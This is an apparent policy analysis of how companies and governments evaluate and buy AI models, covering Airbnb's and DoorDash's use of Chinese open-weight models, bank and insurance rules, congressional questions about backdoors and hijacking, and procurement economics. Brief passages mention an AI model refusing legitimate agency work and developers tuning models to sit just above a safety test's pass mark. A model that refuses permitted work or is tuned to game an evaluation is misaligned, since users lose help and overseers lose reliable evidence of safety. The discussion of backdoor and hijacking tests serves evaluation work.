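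A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier to send a questionnaire to, and its cloud provider's SOC 2 report covers only the cloud provider. Published test results could help, but they are rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine of those had them by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately, but a company downloading their models will usually have to do its own testing. Showing that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones would require the same count for American developers.

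### Pressure from bank supervisors and insurers

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance that called for people independent of a model's developers to examine its design, compare its results with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. The guidance also covered models that banks bought. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with a version that leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The new version still covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model, but not a generative tool that summarises complaints. The bank can also apply the same methods to that tool, and its model-testing team would be well placed to do so.

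Separate US guidance from June 2023 covers all of banks' suppliers. It calls for checks before signing, suitable contract terms, continued monitoring and a plan for ending the relationship. Much of the guidance concerns the supplier's finances, security and subcontractors. If a bank runs a model with free weights on a cloud service, the guidance clearly covers its relationship with the cloud provider, but the bank may have no relationship with the model's developer to review.

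Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would stop using any that support critical functions. The Act sets no accuracy test for language models. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles define a model to include methods with qualitative outputs, so these banks may well have to treat a summariser as a model and validate it.

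Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for them, to exclude losses arising from generative AI from general liability cover. This can leave a company to pay for its own mistakes. The exclusions do not depend on the developer's country or on whether the company chose a safer model.

Armilla, a company that assesses AI products, began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policies pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot that was right 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. Selling such a policy requires measuring the chatbot's accuracy before the cover starts.

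### Airbnb's reasons for using Qwen

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," a Chinese model he called very good, fast and cheap (Fortune, 2025). Airbnb's customer service agent used 13 models at the time, including some from OpenAI and Google. The company used OpenAI's latest models less in the live service because faster and cheaper ones were available.

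By November 2026, Airbnb was using customised Qwen models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powered an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If 1% of those summaries contained a serious error, Airbnb would have 2,500 faulty summaries a day.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called customer service "the hardest problem" because customers who are locked out need a quick answer and a model may invent one, according to Constellation Research's *Airbnb*. Under the approach described in Airbnb's *Eval-driven development*, product teams can set their own evaluation criteria and processes, and a central team provides shared tools and advice. This lets a support team test for the mistakes that matter in support, though it could also allow one team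 to be much less strict than another.

The results Airbnb gave in 2025 were mostly about service. Fortune reported that the company's agent had reduced the number of users who needed a human by 15% and cut the average resolution time from nearly three hours to six seconds. These figures are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of accuracy, since a customer who accepts a wrong answer doesn't ask for a human either.

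Airbnb's main stated safeguard is that US-based providers run the models. According to IANS, the House committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduced the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI activity ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post. That seems to conflict with Chesky's remark a year earlier, unless Airbnb had changed its mix of models or was counting something other than customer service.

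### DoorDash's tests of Kimi

DoorDash has published much more about how it chose a Chinese model for one job. In its code-review tool, a "scout" model reads a proposed software change and flags suspicious parts, then a "reviewer" model investigates the strongest leads. DoorDash tested different pairs of models on 105 past code changes, using a benchmark it calls DashBench. Its engineers helped label the real problems, and staff re-examined the evidence where people and an AI judge disagreed.

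The table shows three of the pairs. In the weighted score, a critical problem counts eight times as much as a minor one.

| Scout and reviewer | Weighted share of problems found | Critical problems found, out of 40 | Cost per code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.6% | 25 | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | 29 | $2.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 65.2% | 32 | $3.81 |

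In a July post on X, DoorDash's AI research team compared the pairs in the first and last rows. The pair with Kimi found more problems at a slightly lower cost, but the two pairs had different reviewers as well as different scouts. With Opus 4.8 as the reviewer in both cases, replacing Sonnet with Kimi cut the cost by 40% and lowered the overall score by about eight points, although the pair found four more critical problems. DoorDash did not report a result for Sonnet with Fable 5, so the improvement may be due more to the new American reviewer than to the Chinese scout.

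This is still better evidence than most buyers have, because DoorDash compared several products on its own work. However, the benchmark measured usefulness, and even the eight of its 105 changes that concerned security or privacy tested only whether the tool could find faults in code. In its account of the benchmark, DoorDash reports no test of whether an attacker could hijack Kimi or whether a hidden trigger could change its behaviour. Such a flaw would be serious in the scout, because the reviewer might never investigate faults that the scout did not report.

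The code reviewer was one of many uses. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny. Cost is a poor measure of risk when models are cheap. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens (fragments of words) in July, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. At DeepSeek's price, $5,000 would buy about 5.7 billion tokens, so a model could write millions of messages to customers and still fall below DoorDash's threshold.

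### What the congressional investigators asked

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP sent their first letters in April 2026. They asked Airbnb for a list of Chinese models, the path customer data took, and internal comparisons with other models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also asked whether Airbnb had independently evaluated the models' weights before deployment and whether anyone had audited them for backdoors.

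Those were reasonable questions, but the chairmen had already concluded that Qwen had "identical structural vulnerabilities" to other Chinese models because Alibaba was subject to the same political rules. Their evidence came from tests of DeepSeek. Later tests of GLM-5.2 showed that developers under the same government can produce models with very different security.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more careful in its July letter to DoorDash, acknowledging that companies could reduce some risks to data by running open weights on infrastructure they chose. The chairmen also wrote that unauthorised distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or another defect, but they considered it relevant to the developer's honesty, and so to whether a company should keep relying on it.

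A company could use the July letter as the basis for a good review form. The committees asked for the cryptographic hash of each model file, the model's permissions and access to tools, and tests for hijacking, insecure code and behaviour set off by a trigger. For each kind of test that DoorDash had skipped, they asked whether it had judged the test irrelevant, relied on someone else's results, accepted the risk or used another safeguard. This format requires the company to record a decision about each skipped test, whereas most questionnaires let a supplier leave a box blank. The same questions would be just as useful for an American model.

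The committees also asked to meet the staff responsible for procurement, security, model evaluation, and legal or compliance review. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) points out that the letter was a request and could not compel an answer. The article advises other companies to document any decision to skip testing as carefully as they document tests. That advice could improve reviews, but it could also lead lawyers to write files mainly for investigators.

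DoorDash said it looked forward to discussing how it used both American and open-weight models safely, according to Quartz (2026). All three companies in the inquiry gave the committees documents and briefings. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront. DoorDash's benchmark only partly supports that criticism, because the company paid close attention to cost but also checked quality in detail and gave the harder work to a more expensive American model.

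### Why other companies blocked DeepSeek

Companies that banned DeepSeek in early 2025 mostly cited concerns about the app and the data it collected. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of companies had asked security firms to block the service, mainly because they feared data could reach the Chinese government. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, told staff not to use DeepSeek at work because of security concerns, and Toyota cited information security for its ban.

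Microsoft treated DeepSeek's app differently from its model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use the app because data might go to China and the answers might contain propaganda. Microsoft had been offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers since January, after what it described as red teaming and safety evaluations.

Country mattered in these decisions mainly because of what the Chinese government could do with data on servers it could reach. Airbnb's policy is consistent with this, since it also kept data away from Chinese servers. Smith's concern about propaganda is different because it could also apply to the model's weights. He said Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful effects but did not explain how, so customers had to trust Microsoft or run their own tests.

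### Staff who use unapproved tools

Many employees break company rules on AI, which limits the effect of an approved list. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and almost half had put company information into public tools. About 70% used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer.

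The survey relies on employees' own accounts, and some will not admit to breaking a rule. Only about two in five said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many others had no rule to break. Companies have bought many more AI tools since the survey, which may have reduced the use of free ones. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university's researchers led the study. The survey's sample is also much larger and broader than those behind most security companies' figures.

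Danish evidence suggests that many staff use chatbots even when their employer doesn't encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. The employers who did not encourage chatbots had not necessarily banned them, so the 47% is not a measure of rule-breaking.

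A company can't treat its approved list as a record of what staff use. It can get a better idea by comparing the list with network logs and expense claims, and by running an anonymous survey. Stricter blocking may reduce unapproved use on office computers but move some of it to personal phones, where the company has no log and no contract covering its data.

A slow review can have the same effect. If the bank takes four months to approve a tool for rewriting emails, some staff will open free accounts, whose terms may let the provider train on what they enter. The bank would do better to approve a well-protected general tool quickly for low-risk work and save its specialists' time for uses such as the complaint summariser, where a missed fact could harm a customer.

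## Whether purchasing rules change what developers build

When a bank rejects a summariser that misses allegations of fraud, it protects its own customers, but the developer can go on selling the same model to other banks. For a purchasing rule to change the model itself, four conditions generally have to hold:

- The buyer accounts for a large enough share of the developer's sales, now or in prospect.
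- The buyer can verify that the developer has met the requirement. Otherwise a false claim earns as much as a true one.
- Meeting the requirement costs the developer less than losing the sale.
- The developer sells one product to all its customers. If it can cheaply make a separate version for one buyer, nobody else benefits.

A small buyer can still get a developer to make a change that costs the developer very little. A buyer that cares only about its own safety can be satisfied with a separate version of the model.

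### How much governments spend with AI developers

Governments seem to account for a small share of the leading developers' revenue, though only Anthropic's share is known even roughly. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic said in March 2026 court filings that it expected more than $500 million a year in recurring revenue from the public sector. Fortune (2026) reported at about that time that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in total revenue that year, so the public sector would account for about 3%.

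Commercial sales then grew so fast that the share would have shrunk even without the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Half a billion dollars is 1.5% of the revenue for those nine months. But the executives expected public-sector sales to reach several billion dollars within five years, and a developer may care more about that prospect than about this year's sales.

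OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but there is no public figure for the government's share. OpenAI's prices give some idea of it. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* sets out the agreement with GSA that followed the $1 deal. Federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and pay half price for usage. The Korean news report *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that more than one million US public servants use ChatGPT and that the agreement could extend to 23 million.

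At the normal fee, licences for one million people would bring in $180 million a year, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Licences for 23 million would bring in about $4.1 billion, or roughly 10%. The prospect of that revenue may explain why OpenAI's rivals also charged almost nothing. Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents a year, and Microsoft offered its Copilot chatbot free for a year. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched to charging for usage when Anthropic's and Google's agreements were about to expire.

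These discounts weaken the government's influence. Suppose a developer spends 40 cents to supply usage with a list price of $1. It makes 60 cents of profit from a commercial customer paying full price and 10 cents from a government customer paying half price. Losing the government customer would therefore cost the developer a sixth as much as losing a commercial customer with the same usage.

A government's purchasing decisions can also influence customers who are not bound by them. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and another customer paused a $15 million one, according to the executives' filings. Figma, a design company that built AI features on Claude, warned investors that it might lose government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Anthropic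 warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

But a developer can grow despite such losses. Quartz reported that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic had more than doubled since February.

### What safety evidence is worth to a supplier

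Suppose a contract would yield $20 million in profit, and safety evidence would raise a supplier's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. The evidence is worth 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, to the supplier. The supplier would pay $200,000 to prepare a self-attestation, but it wouldn't pay $5 million for an independent evaluation, however much more the buyer would learn from it.

If five such buyers accept the same evaluation, it is worth $10 million, and the supplier will pay for it. Three would be enough, since the evaluation would then be worth $6 million.

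For the general condition, let π*ᵢ* be the profit from buyer *i*'s contract, Δ*pᵢ* the increase in the chance of winning it, *aᵢ* the cost of adapting the evidence for that buyer, and *C* the cost of the evidence itself. The evidence pays if

Σ (Δ*pᵢ* π*ᵢ* − *aᵢ*) > *C*

A shared standard helps by letting more buyers accept the same evaluation and by reducing the cost of adapting the evidence for each one. If each of the five buyers demanded its own format and extra tests, at $1 million per buyer, the evaluation would be worth only $5 million after those costs, and the supplier would break even.

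Even if buyers agree on a standard, suppliers may not meet it when buyers also accept something cheaper. Suppose a self-attestation raises a supplier's chance of winning a contract by 8 percentage points and an independent evaluation raises it by 10. Across five buyers, the extra 2 points are worth $2 million, but the evaluation costs $4.8 million more. The supplier will choose the self-attestation unless the evaluation adds at least 4.8 points more. Buyers who want independent tests therefore have to give suppliers noticeably less credit for their own statements.

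A large buyer can also refuse any bid that comes without an evaluation. If a supplier has a 30% chance of winning a single $20 million contract with an evaluation and no chance without one, the evaluation adds $6 million to the supplier's expected revenue.

This changes the model only if the supplier might fail the test. Suppose the five buyers give credit only for a pass, so that a pass is worth $10 million, and the supplier thinks its model has a 40% chance of passing. The expected value is $4 million, so the supplier won't pay $5 million for the test. If $3 million of safety work would raise the chance to 90%, the expected value rises to $9 million against a total cost of $8 million, which gives the supplier a reason to make the model safer and then have it tested. If the test were so easy that the unimproved model had a 95% chance of passing, the supplier would skip the safety work.

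An origin rule does not reward safety work. A Chinese developer that the rule excludes cannot win the contract no matter what safety evidence it presents, so safety work earns it nothing from that buyer. An American developer's chances improve because it has fewer competitors, whether or not it does any safety work.

### Green buildings in California

Some of the best evidence that purchasing rules have effects beyond the buyer's own purchases comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points-based certificate from a nonprofit organisation. The rules did not apply to private buildings.

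Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and environmental attitudes, measured by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. Each additional year a city's rule was in force was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, about 30% of the average total of 7.4. In neighbouring cities with no rule of their own, the increase was about 12%.

When the researchers instead followed the same cities before and after the rules began, the increase in the cities with rules was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in neighbouring cities was. Twenty-six cities is a small sample, and the cities may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

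The proposed explanation is that property developers had been waiting for architects and contractors to learn the standard, while the architects and contractors had been waiting for customers. A city's rule for its own buildings guaranteed them work. More professionals qualified in cities with a rule, and they could then work for private clients. The rules' effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the simpler explanation that the rules made people aware of LEED.

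AI testing may have a similar problem. Few firms will specialise in thorough evaluations until buyers ask for them, and buyers hesitate to require something that few firms can provide. A federal requirement could create enough demand to start an evaluation industry. The table compares the two markets on the four conditions.

| Condition | Green buildings | Federal purchases of AI models |
|---|---|---|
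| Share of sales | Governments paid for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | Probably a few percent at most for Anthropic, unknown for others |
| Verification | An outside body certifies the building | Mostly the supplier's own documents |
| Cost of complying | About $30,000 in extra design and paperwork for a typical project, plus any materials | Little for documents, possibly millions for thorough tests |
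| One product for everyone | No, but the same architects and contractors serve everyone | Often, though suppliers can add separate settings |

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where government is a small customer or where suppliers get few direct benefits. Certified buildings rented for 3–5% more, so private owners had their own reason to seek the certificate. Developers earn a similar premium on a safer model only if customers can tell that it is safer.

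The study also counted LEED registrations rather than measuring energy savings. LEED rewards design features more than energy use, and the evidence on operating costs is mixed. AI safety certificates could likewise spread faster than safer models.

Simcoe and Toffel also point out that suppliers may cluster just above a pass mark. For example, if the mark were refusing 90% of dangerous requests, a developer whose model refused 97% might lower that to 91% to please customers who dislike refusals.

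### Security requirements and changes to AI products

There is less evidence about security requirements. In 2004 the US Air Force merged dozens of Microsoft contracts and arranged for a standard secure configuration of Windows on its computers. Three years later OMB ordered agencies to adopt common secure settings for Windows. The government, a very large buyer, got a safer setup, but ordinary customers' copies kept their default settings. Companies could copy the government's published settings, though nobody seems to have measured how many did.

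The known changes that AI developers have made for government buyers mostly removed restrictions. Anthropic offered to drop most of its usage limits for the military, and it fixed refusals that had caused problems for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fixing the refusals may have made Claude more useful without making it less safe. But a buyer can use its influence to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them, which was EFF's objection to GSA's first draft.

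When Anthropic kept its last two limits, the Pentagon changed suppliers. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, which took the Pentagon's business, said it had kept "full discretion over our safety stack".

There seems to be no public case of a developer retraining a general-purpose model to make it safer for every customer because a purchasing rule required it. This is only weak evidence against a wide effect, since GSA's clause took effect in October 2026 and developers rarely explain why they trained a model the way they did. But the argument for a wide effect still depends mostly on evidence from other industries.

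### The argument in *AI Governance through Markets*

Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks can supplement regulation by giving developers financial reasons to reduce risk. They don't claim that markets are enough on their own.

Tomei and colleagues put the US military's budget at $916 billion a year. Suppliers that want a share of it, including foreign companies, must follow detailed rules on security, performance and reporting. Tomei and colleagues add that Walmart and Apple influence their suppliers' labour conditions and product quality in much the same way. They propose that AI developers who meet set risk benchmarks should get easier access to contracts.

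The Pentagon's influence over an AI developer depends on its share of the developer's profits. Its total budget is a poor measure of that influence, because most of the money goes to things other than AI. Walmart can change how a small clothing factory works because the factory may depend on Walmart's business, but Anthropic does not depend on the Pentagon in this way.

Their examples of purchasing standards also fit AI less well than they suggest. They describe the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification as a technical safety standard for AI, but it covers how contractors protect government information, not how a model behaves. They compare their proposed benchmarks to the US review of new medical devices, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The law requires that review before the maker can sell the device to anyone, so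 the maker can't avoid it by giving up one customer.

Their historical case is the Apollo programme, in which NASA's strict requirements helped produce reliable computers and electronics that later had civilian uses. But NASA also paid for much of the engineering and was a leading customer for early integrated circuits. They say NASA's purchasing is based on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect in 1984, 12 years after the last Moon landing. Apollo is better evidence that a dominant buyer with a large budget can change what developers build than that contract clauses can.

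Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment with a formula:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the expected financial return, *σ*(*X*) is how much the return could vary, and *λ* is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose an agency expects a summariser to save it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and *λ* is 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is $8 million. If an evaluation halved the standard deviation, the value would rise to $9 million, so the agency should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the evaluation.

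The formula explains why a buyer might pay for evidence, but it includes only the buyer's own gains and losses unless someone adds other people's. If the summariser's omissions cost claimants $3 million that the agency never has to repay, the value to the agency stays the same. Purchasing then gives the developer no reason to prevent that harm unless a law or contract term makes the buyer or supplier pay for it. This is the main gap in the argument, because many of the worst risks from AI fall on people who didn't buy the product.

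The argument also depends on buyers having comparable information. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures, and they call universal measures of AI safety and reliability "imperative". The GovAI Coalition already had a standard form, but suppliers still gave vague answers on it. A standard form helps only if buyers reject inadequate answers and someone checks that the rest are true.

### Costs for small suppliers

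Tomei and colleagues concede that expensive requirements keep companies out of the market. In the earlier illustration, a large developer bidding for five contracts gains $10 million from a $5 million evaluation, while a small firm bidding for one of them gains only $2 million. If the buyer requires the evaluation, the small firm may not bid, leaving the buyer with less choice and perhaps a higher price. FedRAMP's costs, which can run into millions of dollars, suggest that the worry is realistic.

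Defenders of such rules can reply that the government could pay for part of the test. If it paid $4 million of the $5 million, the small firm would spend $1 million to gain $2 million. Buyers could also require full evaluations only for high-risk uses, so a firm selling a tool for drafting emails would need much less testing. A good test can also help an unknown firm compete, because buyers without evidence tend to choose a well-known firm.

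These replies work better for testing requirements than for rules about a model's country of origin. A subsidy can lower the price of an evaluation, but it can't change where a model was developed. An origin rule may also impose costs on companies that have nothing to remove, as Section 889 did when it made contractors search for Huawei equipment.

### Separate versions and conflicting demands

A developer that finds a government requirement expensive or unpopular can meet it only for government customers. Large cloud companies already run separate services for US agencies, and these services often get new features later than the commercial versions. An AI model in such a service could also get safety fixes later.

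Sometimes, however, it is better for developers to build a separate version for the government. If officials use a neutrality rule to push a model's answers toward their own politics, a separate version keeps that influence away from the public. A requirement to resist hijacking is different because almost every customer would benefit from it.

Governments can also want different things from the same model. California's order calls for suppliers to explain their safeguards against harmful bias, while GSA's clause lets federal officials test for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose a model adds a warning about discrimination when a manager asks for help writing a job advertisement. California might count the warning as a safeguard, while a federal tester might count it as ideological content. The supplier could turn the warning on only for California, but would then have two configurations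 to test and maintain.

Some variation in purchasing rules is useful, because governments can compare results and voters in different places may want different things. Variation costs less if governments share a testing method, even when they disagree about the pass mark. Two governments could, for example, use the same few thousand prompts and scoring rules, then decide separately how many warnings to accept.

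### Rules that change with the administration

Suppliers also have to guess how long a requirement will last. The Trump administration replaced OMB's Biden-era memorandum on buying AI after about six months, and M-26-04 is due to last only two years.

Uncertainty of this kind discourages expensive safety work. Suppose an investment of $5 million would earn a supplier $2 million a year for as long as a rule lasts. If the rule is certain to last four years, the supplier earns $8 million. If there is a 40% chance after each year that the government will drop it, the expected earnings over four years are

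2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³) ≈ $4.4 million

The investment no longer pays. The supplier may instead choose a filter or a document that it can drop when the rule changes.

Elected governments should be able to change what they buy, and rules about a technology this new need frequent revision, but revising a test is less disruptive than abandoning the requirement to test. Congress could require testing by statute and let a technical body such as NIST update the questions. Suppliers could then invest in testing with more confidence, and the government could replace questions that developers had learned to pass.
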